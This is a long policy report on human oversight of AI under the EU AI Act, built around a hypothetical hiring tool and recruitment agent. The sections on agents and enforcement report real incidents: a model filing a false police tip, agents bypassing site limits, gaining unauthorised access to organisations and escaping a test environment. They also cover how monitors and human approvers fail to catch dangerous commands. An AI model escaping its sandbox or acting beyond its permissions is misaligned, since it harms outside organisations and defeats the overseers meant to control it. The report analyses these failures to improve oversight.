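Suppose the hiring tool displays the sentence, "The applicant has relevant experience but lacks the degree required for this position." This sounds reasonable, and the recruiter has to read the CV to discover that it is false. A better screen would show the line "Licenciatura em Logística" from the CV, with the note "not recognised as a degree". She could check the note in seconds, even if she doesn't speak Portuguese.

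Links to sources have a similar advantage. In an experiment that Welzel and Vincent describe, explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while clickable sources helped people rely on correct suggestions and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones. However, a model can invent a source, so the link has to lead to a real document.

A recruiter can check every source the tool links to and still miss something the tool left out. If the tool reports "no matching degree", there may be no line in the CV for it to link to. The screen therefore also needs to list the entries that the tool could not classify, so that the recruiter can look for the degree there.

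An AI can also state its uncertainty. Welzel and Vincent report that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, although the effect depended on the wording. Such warnings work only if the AI is uncertain when it is wrong, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models still can't easily produce reliable uncertainty estimates. The same problem limits adaptive explanations, which show alternative answers when the AI's confidence is low. The hiring tool showed no sign of difficulty when it misread the Portuguese CV, so it would probably show neither a warning nor an alternative.

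### Awareness delivered on the screen

Some interfaces teach people about the AI while they use it, which makes them a kind of literacy training. Gao and colleagues asked 149 people in India and the United States to write short texts with an AI that suggested wording. Before writing, some saw a chart of values attributed to the AI on subjects such as religion and trust. Seeing the chart reduced the AI's share of the final text by 20% on average.

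The result shows that a brief notice can change behaviour. But the experiment had no right or wrong suggestions, so it can't show whether people relied on the AI more wisely. Most of the suggestions were neutral towards the values in the chart, which suggests that people became more reserved about the AI's suggestions in general. Showing a recruiter a chart of the hiring tool's biases might similarly make her reject good recommendations along with biased ones.

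Welzel and Vincent tried a display that showed writers, as they worked, how closely their text resembled the AI's suggestions. Four people tested it, and the evidence suggests that they became more aware of what they had reused. Such a display would fit the wording of Article 14, which refers to remaining aware of automation bias, but users would not necessarily correct more errors as a result.

### What checking costs

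In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time. They hired 106 freelancers to judge a language model's answers to 48 questions. Participants read each answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online, for a total of roughly 16 hours each. Half of the participants also received a list of questions to investigate, which the same AI had written.

The guidance did not improve accuracy. Participants with it answered 73% of the questions correctly and those without it 74%, while the AI's answers were right 75% of the time. In the first of two recruitment waves, the guidance slightly reduced accuracy. Doing research also made both groups more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. People may have searched for support for an answer they had already seen, and some of the suggested questions would not have led them to the mistake.

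The model dates from 2023 and the participants were not experts, so the result may differ for professionals with current tools. It is still a reason not to measure oversight by the hours people spend on it, since an employer could pay for 16 hours of checking and get decisions no better than the tool's own.

If the recruiter must judge all 1,000 applications before seeing any scores, she has to read every CV in full, which takes about 50 hours, compared with 27 under the earlier oversight plan. Applying the rule only to the 320 applications she already reads closely would add 80 minutes, if she takes 15 seconds to record each decision.

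Users' acceptance of a feature matters because they can work around one they dislike. A recruiter who must enter a decision before seeing the score could type "reject" every time and change it later. The log would then record that she decided first, although she had hardly looked at the CV. An employer should test the feature under normal deadlines, not only in a demonstration.

### Training and interface changes compared

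The studies used different tasks and measured different things, so their effects can't be ranked by size. But the studies differ in what happened when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| Measure | When the AI is wrong or manipulative | When the AI is right or legitimate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-hour AI course for doctors | Wrong advice still lowers scores; effect of the course unknown | Effect of the course unknown | 20 hours per person |
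| Role-play as a language model | Fewer people comply | Fewer people comply here too | 15 minutes per person |
| Forced thinking | Less overreliance | Unclear | Time and user satisfaction |
| Arguments for both answers | More correct decisions | No clear loss | Extra reading for each case |
| Explanations | Trust can increase | Trust can increase | Extra reading for each case |
| Clickable sources | Less acceptance | Supports acceptance | Time to open and read them |
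| Stated uncertainty | Less overreliance with some wordings | Unclear | Little reading, but needs reliable estimates |

The evidence that interface changes help people handle wrong advice is somewhat better than the evidence for training, because researchers have compared people with and without the changes. Clickable sources look the most promising, since they helped people with both correct and wrong advice. But no measure in the table reliably made people and AI together more accurate than the AI alone, so an employer can't count on any of them to turn a weak reviewer into a reliable safeguard.

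There is little evidence on how long the effects of training or interface changes last. Fan and colleagues tested people immediately after the course and call for longer studies. An interface feature is still there months later, when a recruiter may have forgotten her training, but she may have stopped noticing the feature. The freelancers judged answers over several weeks, but the guidance they received had shown no benefit to track over time.

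Improvements in AI could weaken either approach. Recchia and colleagues re-analysed data from earlier, more optimistic work on people questioning an AI. They found that participants probably did well partly because they knew things the AI did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Looking for contradictions will also fail if a model is wrong but consistent. A recruiter keeps more of her advantage where she has information the tool lacks, such as what her company's planners do all day.

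The provider pays once to improve the screen for every customer, while each employer has to pay for training again whenever a recruiter leaves or the tool changes. If an error affects many employers, such as the tool failing to recognise some degrees, changing the screen is usually cheaper. Training is better suited to problems specific to one employer's jobs or applicants.

Training and interface changes can also support each other. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from language models when they also receive literacy training, or when the AI is part of a collaborative workflow. A recruiter who has learned why unrecognised entries matter is more likely to read them, provided the screen shows them.

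### Practice on the tool's own mistakes

The best-supported training is practice on the system's actual errors, with feedback after each decision. The evidence comes from the blood-cell field experiment and the re-analysis of 74 studies, where feedback seemed to help. This evidence is mostly indirect, because neither source tested AI literacy training.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a similar pilot for second-year medical students, which combined a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits with an exercise in which they used a chatbot. The exercise at least gives students AI output to judge, which a lecture alone does not.

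The logistics company could build a three-hour exercise from 60 past applications, allowing three minutes for each. The tool would be right about 45 and wrong about 15. The recruiter would make each decision on the normal screen, then immediately see the agreed answer and the reason for it. As with seeded test cases, the correct recommendations discourage the recruiter from distrusting everything the tool recommends.

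Someone other than the recruiter must also decide on the right answers. If she has always turned down applicants with career breaks, and the company uses her old decisions as the answer key, the exercise will reward the habit it should correct. The company could instead ask two people who manage planners to review those applications blind.

The provider should supply examples of known errors, since one employer will see only a few of them. The employer can add mistakes from its own records. After each major update, the employer should replace examples of errors that the tool no longer makes, or the recruiter will practise looking for the wrong errors.

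A provider with many customers could test whether the practice exercise works better than a new screen by randomly dividing 200 recruiters into four groups: one with the exercise, one with the new screen, one with both and one with neither. All of them would review the same past applications, then a new set three months later. Comparing the groups would show how each measure changed the catch rate and the false override rate, and whether the effect lasted. The groups without the exercise would also provide the untrained comparison that the trial of AI-trained doctors lacked.

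## Overseeing AI agents

A recruiter's practice exercise makes sense if the tool gives one recommendation per applicant and then waits for her, but an AI agent can continue without her. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages.

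Suppose the logistics company replaces its screening tool with a recruitment agent. The agent reads each CV, looks up qualifications, emails applicants for missing documents and updates the company's records. It then books an interview or sends a rejection. If this takes 12 actions per applicant (an invented figure), 1,000 applications produce 12,000 actions.

### More actions, and less time to correct them

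Checking each action for ten seconds would take the recruiter 33 hours, and ten seconds isn't long enough to read a CV. Small error rates also add up over the several actions in an application. If each action is right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, about 11% of applications contain at least one wrong action. A recruiter who spot-checks single actions would find a mistake in about one of every hundred, and could easily overestimate the agent's reliability.

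Some errors are visible only when an agent's actions are viewed in sequence. For example, an agent screening job applications can't match a Portuguese graduate's degree, so it emails her for a certified translation and gives her two days, but she needs a week. When no reply arrives, the agent closes her application as "withdrawn". Asking for a document and closing a file when an applicant doesn't respond are both normal steps, but together they exclude an applicant who needed more time. Because her application is marked as withdrawn, it doesn't appear on the list of rejections that the recruiter checks.

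The speed of AI agents limits people's chance to step in. Anthropic found that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code, its programming agent, lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026. But the length exceeded by one stretch in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September to more than 45 minutes in January.

In the same data, only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's service for business customers and developers were irreversible. Nearly half of all actions there were in software engineering, where people can usually test and review work before releasing it. In hiring, by contrast, an agent that sends each applicant a single email takes one irreversible action out of every 12, or about 8%.

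### When an agent is a high-risk system

The AI Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, so working independently doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk. Agents that recruit staff or score loan applicants are high-risk because both uses are on the Act's high-risk list. An agent that writes software usually falls outside the list, even if it runs for hours unwatched and could delete a customer's database.

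The exemption for minor tasks doesn't cover the recruitment agent, because the agent profiles applicants. Its provider would also struggle to justify the exemption by splitting the agent into 12 small steps and calling each one procedural, since together the steps determine who gets an interview.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify. An employer can become the provider of a high-risk system by telling an ordinary office agent or a chatbot to screen applicants, and one typed instruction may be enough. Until the high-risk duties start, employers using such agents are still bound by the literacy duty and the GDPR's limits on automatic rejections.

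### The five abilities in Article 14(4), applied to an agent

Article 14(4) fits best where a system produces an output and a person then considers it. All five abilities it requires for human overseers are harder to provide when the system is an agent.

Under point (a) of the text published by the European Commission, the overseer must understand the system's capacities and monitor it for "unexpected performance". An agent's capacities depend on its tools and permissions as well as its model. The recruiter may know how well the agent reads CVs without knowing that it can close an application. To monitor it, she needs a display that groups actions by applicant, so that an unanswered email followed by a closed application stands out.

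Point (b) concerns awareness of automation bias, particularly with systems that inform or advise a person's decision. An agent that asks for permission fits this description, since the recruiter may approve its requests out of habit. If the agent doesn't ask, she has no decision to make, and over-reliance means she doesn't check what it does at all.

Correct interpretation under point (c) now includes interpreting the agent's own reports. A line such as "14 applicants withdrew" may match the database and still mislead the person overseeing the agent about what happened to those 14 people, so she needs access to the actions behind the summary.

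Point (d), the power to disregard, override or reverse an output, causes the most difficulty. The recruiter can reopen a closed file, but she can't unsend a rejection, and the applicant may have accepted another job in the meantime. For irreversible actions, this power is useful only if the agent pauses before acting, so the provider has to build in that pause.

Point (e) mentions a stop button, which is easy to add, but the system must also halt "in a safe state". An agent that stops halfway may leave interviews booked that nobody has confirmed, so the provider has to decide in advance which tasks the agent will complete when stopped and which it will undo. Someone also has to notice a reason to press the button.

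### What users approve and when they interrupt

The best recent figures come from Anthropic's own products, mainly Claude Code. New users let it run without approving any individual action in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, Anthropic found that this share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

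Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and monitor the work, intervening when necessary. However, The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that these users "don't intervene much more often". Their interruption rate almost doubles with experience, but about 91% of turns still run without interruption. Interruptions are also a poor measure of caught errors. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

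People were less involved on more complex tasks. Anthropic's classifier labeled 87% of actions on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none.

Users approve 97% of the permission requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like an override log, that figure alone doesn't show how carefully they check. To test this, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. It also ran the same commands through an automated check.

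| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89%. If the testers had reviewed everything the check let through and behaved the same way, the two together would have caught only 89.6%. The testers' catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

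These results favour a product that Anthropic sells, and the testers weren't risking any of their own work. More importantly, the results don't include the check's false override rate, meaning how often it blocked safe commands. Still, a catch rate of 5% after 50 requests is a serious problem for any plan that has a recruiter approve 12,000 actions.

People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Some of these rejections must reflect taste or a change of mind, so the figure doesn't measure how often users catch errors. But a reviewer can judge a plan as a whole. If the recruitment agent's plan included the two-day deadline, the recruiter could change it to two weeks, and that one correction would protect every applicant who needs a translation.

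### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders, indicating that the sender might have information about one of the cases. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had asked the model to generate example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them.

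The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. It is unclear how many of the 81 days passed before Anthropic noticed.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. That seems fair for this tip, though spam marking at the receiving end, rather than anyone overseeing the agent, prevented the harm.

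The model had also roughly followed its instructions, since filling in a form is an obvious example task for a page that contains one. An overseer who checked the record only for disobedience could have found nothing wrong. Someone who had considered the instructions beforehand might have asked which pages could be randomly selected.

Finding security incidents afterwards is slow because AI agents produce so many activity records. After four such incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A person spending one minute on each would have needed around 90 working years. A smaller search had missed an incident from January, which the company found only in August.

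Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases that involved American government agencies, notified each agency, and began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). The suspension was meant to last while the company strengthened its monitoring and safeguards, according to the French news report *Anthropic : des agents IA contournent des protections et sèment le trouble* (24matins, 2026).

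The suspension restricted the system's environment. A model without a connection to the live web can't send a form to the police, however tired or inattentive its overseers are. The suspension presumably also made Anthropic's tests of how models use the web somewhat less realistic. An employer can't completely disconnect an agent that has to email applicants.

### Alternatives to approving every action

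The recruitment agent could update records freely and ask for the recruiter's approval only before consequential actions, namely rejecting an applicant or closing a file. She would then make about 1,000 decisions instead of 12,000 and could give each one more attention.

This approach depends on someone correctly deciding in advance which actions need approval. The email with the two-day deadline looks routine, so a provider would probably let the agent send it without approval. Requiring approval before closing a file helps only if the screen shows why the file is closing, because a recruiter who sees only "no reply received" will agree.

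**Limits on permissions.** The company could let the agent draft emails without sending them, or deny it access to health information. Such limits don't depend on anyone's alertness, but they make the agent less useful and need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* makes this point about sandboxes, which isolate an agent's tools to prevent damage outside the sandbox and must be configured for each new capability. Users who find the limits annoying may remove them, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

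Software can check every action an AI agent takes and pass the doubtful ones to a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one example. When a model appears to be trying to leave a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, a classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts someone.

Such a monitor probably wouldn't have caught the Philadelphia tip, because the model was supposed to be using the web. Monitoring finds the kinds of error that its designers defined. As with the missing "check by hand" label, a recruiter who receives 300 alerts may also assume that the other 11,700 actions were fine. The company would also have to give her a random sample of unflagged applications, with the sequence of actions for each.

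The 89% catch rate for dangerous commands doesn't apply to hiring either, because an unreasonable deadline is much harder to notice than a command that deletes files. Even for programming, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### Do the alternatives count as human oversight?

Article 14 lets providers build oversight measures into the system and doesn't require a person to approve every action. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that technology may support. Their definition includes people who watch for patterns over days or weeks, so a recruiter who handles alerts and a technician who studies closed applications could both count as overseers.

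Anthropic argues that lawmakers shouldn't mandate approval of every action, because this would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It sells agents, so it has an interest in lighter rules. But its experiment gives the argument some support, because a rule that produces a 5% catch rate offers people very little protection.

The argument against counting automated controls as human oversight starts with the words "natural persons" in Article 14(1). If software blocks an agent's action and no person ever learns of it, no person has overseen that action. The software may be an excellent safeguard, but it falls under the design duties. A provider that also counted it as human oversight would be using one safeguard to meet two requirements.

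The overseer could also become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for harm she had no way to prevent. A recruiter is in this position if her job description includes "supervising" 12,000 actions but she receives alerts only after the emails have gone out.

The most useful test of oversight is whether a person has enough information to see that something is wrong and can change the outcome before it becomes irreversible. Holding each rejection until the recruiter has seen the applicant's CV and the agent's actions passes this test, as does an alert that pauses the agent until she responds. Denying the agent access to health information doesn't involve her, so the provider should document it as a design measure. A monthly review of closed files comes too late for the applicants in them, but it can still count as oversight of the agent's future work if the reviewer has the power to change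 how the agent operates.

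## Proving and penalising a failure

If the recruitment agent wrongly closes an applicant's file and nobody corrects it in time, she can complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority then has to identify the duty that someone broke, prove the breach and choose a penalty. How much of this it can do depends on the duty, because the fines, start dates and evidence differ.

### What a breach can cost

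Article 99 of the AI Act sets maximum fines for most breaches, and Article 101 does the same for providers of general-purpose models. Each maximum is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, normally whichever is higher.

| Breach | Maximum fine | Who enforces | Can it lead to a fine now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% | National authorities or EU bodies, depending on the system | Yes |
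| Duties of general-purpose model providers | €15 million or 3% | The Commission's AI Office | Yes |
| Duties to disclose or label AI | €15 million or 3% | National authorities or EU bodies, depending on the system | Yes |
| Provider and deployer duties for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | Mainly national authorities | No |
| Literacy duty | None in the Act | National authorities | Only if national law provides for one |

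A chart by the law firm Steptoe puts the high-risk duties of providers and deployers in the same penalty tier. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a breach of Article 14 is punishable through Article 16, which obliges providers to ensure that their high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements. The tier directly covers Article 26, which contains the employer's duty to appoint a competent overseer.

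For SMEs, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. An SME with a turnover of €20 million therefore risks at most €600,000 for a high-risk breach, while a group with a turnover of €2 billion risks up to €60 million. Article 99, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, also requires member states to consider the interests of small mid-caps, companies just above SME size. The logistics company, with 300 employees, is probably one of them.

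Article 4 is in none of these tiers. Member states must still set penalties for breaches of the Act, which can include warnings and other non-monetary measures. The same ten-minute chatbot video could therefore lead to a fine in one country and a warning in another.

Italy passed its own AI law, Law 132, in September 2025, but left the detailed penalties to later government decrees. Spain's government presented a bill with graduated fines in March 2025. One of the bill's examples of a serious breach was an unsupervised biometric attendance system at work, which is a failure of oversight rather than literacy. It is unclear whether Italy, Spain, Germany or the Netherlands now has a fine specifically for Article 4. An employer can check whether the national list of offences names Article 4, because an authority generally needs that legal basis to impose a fine.

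No authority in these four countries appears to have published a penalty for an Article 4 breach by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that employers are complying, because national supervision began only in August.

A future Article 4 case would depend mostly on documents. The authority would not need to find a wrongly rejected applicant, and an employer that did nothing to comply would be easy to catch.

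### Why there is no Article 14 case yet

The high-risk duties don't start until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, providers can't breach Article 14 and employers can't breach Article 26. An authority can't fine an employer in 2028 for a recruiter's careless review in 2026.

The first cases will probably concern new or significantly changed systems, because many older ones are exempt. An authority needs time to receive complaints, collect records and hear the company's side, so a first decision before 2028 is unlikely.

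### Why automation bias is hard to prove

Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. An authority can't observe awareness directly because it is a state of mind. But Laux and Ruschemeier point out that courts already determine states of mind under established rules of evidence, for example when they decide whether a defendant acted with intent.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that if automation bias occurs, that could itself be evidence that the provider or the deployer failed. They reject the defence that a provider only had to make awareness of the bias possible, because oversight has to be effective.

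That argument helps an authority only if it can show that the bias occurred, and Laux and Ruschemeier warn that one decision will rarely be enough. Suppose the recruiter confirmed the Portuguese graduate's rejection. If a good recruiter misses 40% of the tool's errors and a poor one misses 95%, the poor recruiter is only about 2.4 times as likely as the good one to make this mistake.

Ten misses out of ten would be about 5,700 times as likely from the poor recruiter if the misses are independent. If all ten applicants had Portuguese degrees, the misses aren't independent, because one gap in the recruiter's knowledge would explain them all.

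Even a long series of misses isn't proof that the tool caused them. Readers in the Nottingham mammography experiment would probably have missed nearly half of the cancers they missed with AI even without it, and nobody can tell from one patient's file whether hers was among those.

An authority could separate the two causes by having the recruiter judge similar applications with and without the tool's score. But Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-enacting an oversight process would usually cost too much and take too long. A standardised test of automation bias might be cheaper, though they are cautious about this too. They give the example of the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure unconscious bias. Researchers still dispute how well it predicts behaviour, which reduces its value as evidence.

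The right answer may also be in dispute. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from Langer and colleagues, in which a provider declares that its tool will select women at a rate at least 80% of that for men. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's own standard. If the tool had selected one more woman, the two rates would have been equal.

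The employer may still consider the selection fair. Its overseer isn't bound by the provider's percentage. She has to consider EU non-discrimination law, where courts have relied less on statistics than on context and judicial intuition. If she leaves the list unchanged, an authority would struggle to prove that she relied too much on the tool, because she may have disagreed with the provider about what fairness requires.

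### Logs, decision times and experts

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that, for now, expert testimony is the only viable way to prove automation bias. A psychologist could examine the conditions in which the recruiter worked, including what the company had told her about the bias and how quickly she made her decisions.

Suppose the log shows that she confirmed 680 rejections in 45 minutes, or about four seconds each. She can't have compared each CV with the extracted facts in that time. Long decision times are more ambiguous, because she may have left an application open while she answered the telephone. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers spent 20 minutes on each answer and still didn't become more accurate than the AI.

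The expert can compare the log with the provider's technical documentation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, lists what this documentation must contain, including a description of the oversight measures that Article 14 requires and the changes the provider makes to the system over time. If the provider assumed one minute per rejection in the documentation and the log shows four seconds, the expert has a clear discrepancy to explain.

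If such a case reaches the EU Court of Justice, the choice of expert may matter a great deal. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the court is reluctant to investigate facts itself and relies heavily on what the parties submit. In earlier cases involving scientific uncertainty, it paid attention to the experts' credentials, their field and whether they worked for public or private institutions. A large provider can probably afford a more impressive expert than a rejected applicant.

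A regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by basing its case on the recruiter's working conditions instead of trying to prove bias. If she needed her manager's permission for every override, she lacked the authority that Article 26 requires, whether or not she ever made a mistake. The regulator can establish this from a job description and two interviews.

### A system can take the same test twice

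An authority can gather evidence more easily when it suspects the tool itself. It could submit 200 CVs twice, first with the applicant's degree under its Dutch name and then under its Portuguese name. If the recommendation changes for 60 of them, the authority has found a pattern, regardless of what anyone at the provider was thinking. The same test is less reliable with a recruiter, because she may remember the first version of a CV or guess why she is reading it again.

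This advantage depends on what authorities can access. According to Steptoe, they can require providers of high-risk systems to give them full access to documentation. But they also need the version of the tool that rejected the applicant, which the provider may have replaced. If the tool runs on a language model, it may give different answers to the same CV, so authorities would have to run each pair of CVs several times.

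The test shows what the tool does, but not whether the provider broke the law. The provider can still argue that the tool's accuracy is "appropriate" under Article 15, or that no technically feasible change would have removed the error. But an authority is in a much better position arguing about a known defect than about whether a recruiter was paying attention.

It may also be the first outsider to examine the system. Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, which applies to hiring tools, the provider itself verifies that its system meets the requirements, and no independent body has to test the tool before it goes on sale.

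### The Commission's first requests to model providers

The AI Act's best-documented enforcement so far concerns the companies that make general-purpose models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and documents from these companies, access their models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

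The Commission first used these powers in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

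A company that ignores such a request receives a second one and risks a fine if it ignores that too. The procedure is slow, but it requires the company that holds the evidence to produce it.

In October the requests became linked to two incidents from the summer. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

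Official statements confirm only part of this account. On 14 October, Virkkunen said in a speech in Dublin that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, but she didn't name any company. Five days earlier, she had told a meeting of the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The European Commission had called the meeting specially, partly to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

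A Commission spokesperson later told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has therefore confirmed the requests but not a formal investigation, which Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected to open in December or January.

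The companies may be able to argue that the Act doesn't apply. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned that reading. The exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but the companies could reply that they never intended to test anything on another organisation's computers.

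Duties on a model and its maker are easier to investigate in one respect, because the AI Office can order the maker to produce test records and can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission also runs a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with providers, which could help it find problems the records leave out. But four months after enforcement began, the Commission has published no finding that either company broke the law.

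Staffing may limit how many such cases the AI Office can handle. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. These powers also apply to model providers, not deployers of high-risk systems, so they wouldn't reach the logistics company.

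### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Courts have several years' experience with a duty that falls almost entirely on people. A lawyer who files a document is responsible for the cases it cites, regardless of which tool found them. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which is decades older than generative AI, treats a lawyer's signature as confirmation that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments have a proper basis.

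Some courts have since made the duty more explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* describes a change to one set of court rules that requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The company that made the chatbot has no duty under these rules.

In the first widely publicised case, a New York judge imposed a $5,000 fine in 2023 over a brief containing six invented cases. The software developer Simon Willison hoped the story would spread far enough to protect other lawyers from the same mistake, but he later called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025).

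The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a worldwide database of such cases. It had 206 entries in July 2025, according to NPR (2025), and 1,545 on 4 June 2026, according to the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill AI (2026). It grew by about four cases a day between July 2025 and June 2026, and by about five a day from then until October.

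Many of the penalties for AI errors in legal briefs seem modest beside the fines in the AI Act. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course about using AI in legal practice. The judge wrote that ignorance of AI's risks "is no longer an excuse". Some orders are more expensive. In 2025, a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,100 for a brief with invented citations.

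The financial penalty is probably not the main deterrent. Charlotin told AFP that such lawyers lose their credibility, although some still win on the merits. The lawyer fined $1,000 won part of his motion.

Suppose a brief written with AI has a 2% chance of containing an invented case, the court notices 40% of those cases and the fine is $5,000. The expected fine for not checking is then $40, much less than an hour of a lawyer's time costs. A lawyer who thinks only about fines would therefore skip the check, but one who worries about losing clients or a licence would do it.

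### Why a rising count doesn't prove that deterrence fails

The database's growth does not prove that penalties don't work, because it is a cumulative list whose total can fall only if Charlotin removes cases. The daily rate is more informative, but it still reflects several simultaneous changes.

More people probably now use AI to write legal documents. Judges and opposing lawyers also know to look for invented cases and have better tools for finding them.

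| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share with an invented case | 2% | 0.5% |
| Filings with an invented case | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Share that a court identifies | 10% | 40% |
| Recorded cases | 200 | 2,000 |

Recorded cases rise tenfold, although each filing is now only a quarter as likely to contain an invented case. Deterrence may have worked on individual lawyers even though the courts received more than twice as many bad filings.

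Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. A party can be someone without a lawyer, who has no professional licence to lose and may never have heard of the earlier penalties, so the database is not a count of careless lawyers. It also misses some cases. Charlotin told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more".

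A better test would check every citation in a random sample of filings from before and after a court introduced a verification rule. Researchers would also need to compare the results with those from similar courts without the rule. They could also measure how often lawyers repeat the mistake after a fine, which would show how the penalty affects people who certainly know about it.

The thousands of recorded cases show that a clear duty and personal penalties haven't eliminated the error. This is discouraging for other duties on people, because citations are unusually well suited to human checking. A lawyer can usually find out in a few minutes whether a case exists, using a source independent of the AI. She chooses the tool and signs the document herself, and the opposing side has a strong reason to expose her mistakes.

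The recruiter has few of these advantages. Her employer chose the tool and set her deadline, no opponent reads her decisions, and nobody can look up whether an applicant would have been a good planner. Fining her personally would mostly punish her for conditions that other people created.

Better tools reduce the burden on lawyers but don't remove it. Some legal research tools base their answers on real documents, yet UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of their answers. Newer products may do better. The remaining errors are also harder to spot, because a real case that doesn't support the argument looks more convincing than an invented one.

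Checking the document itself would help whether or not the lawyer was careful. Charlotin offers an automated reference checker, and courts could build a similar one into their electronic filing systems to reject citations that match no known case before a judge sees them. It would be less reliable at catching real cases that a lawyer has misdescribed, so lawyers would still have to read the cases they cite.

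### Compensation for defective software

A fine under the AI Act doesn't compensate the person harmed by the error. For some kinds of harm, that person can claim compensation from the manufacturer under the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853). Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. A 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products.

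The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it wasn't careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

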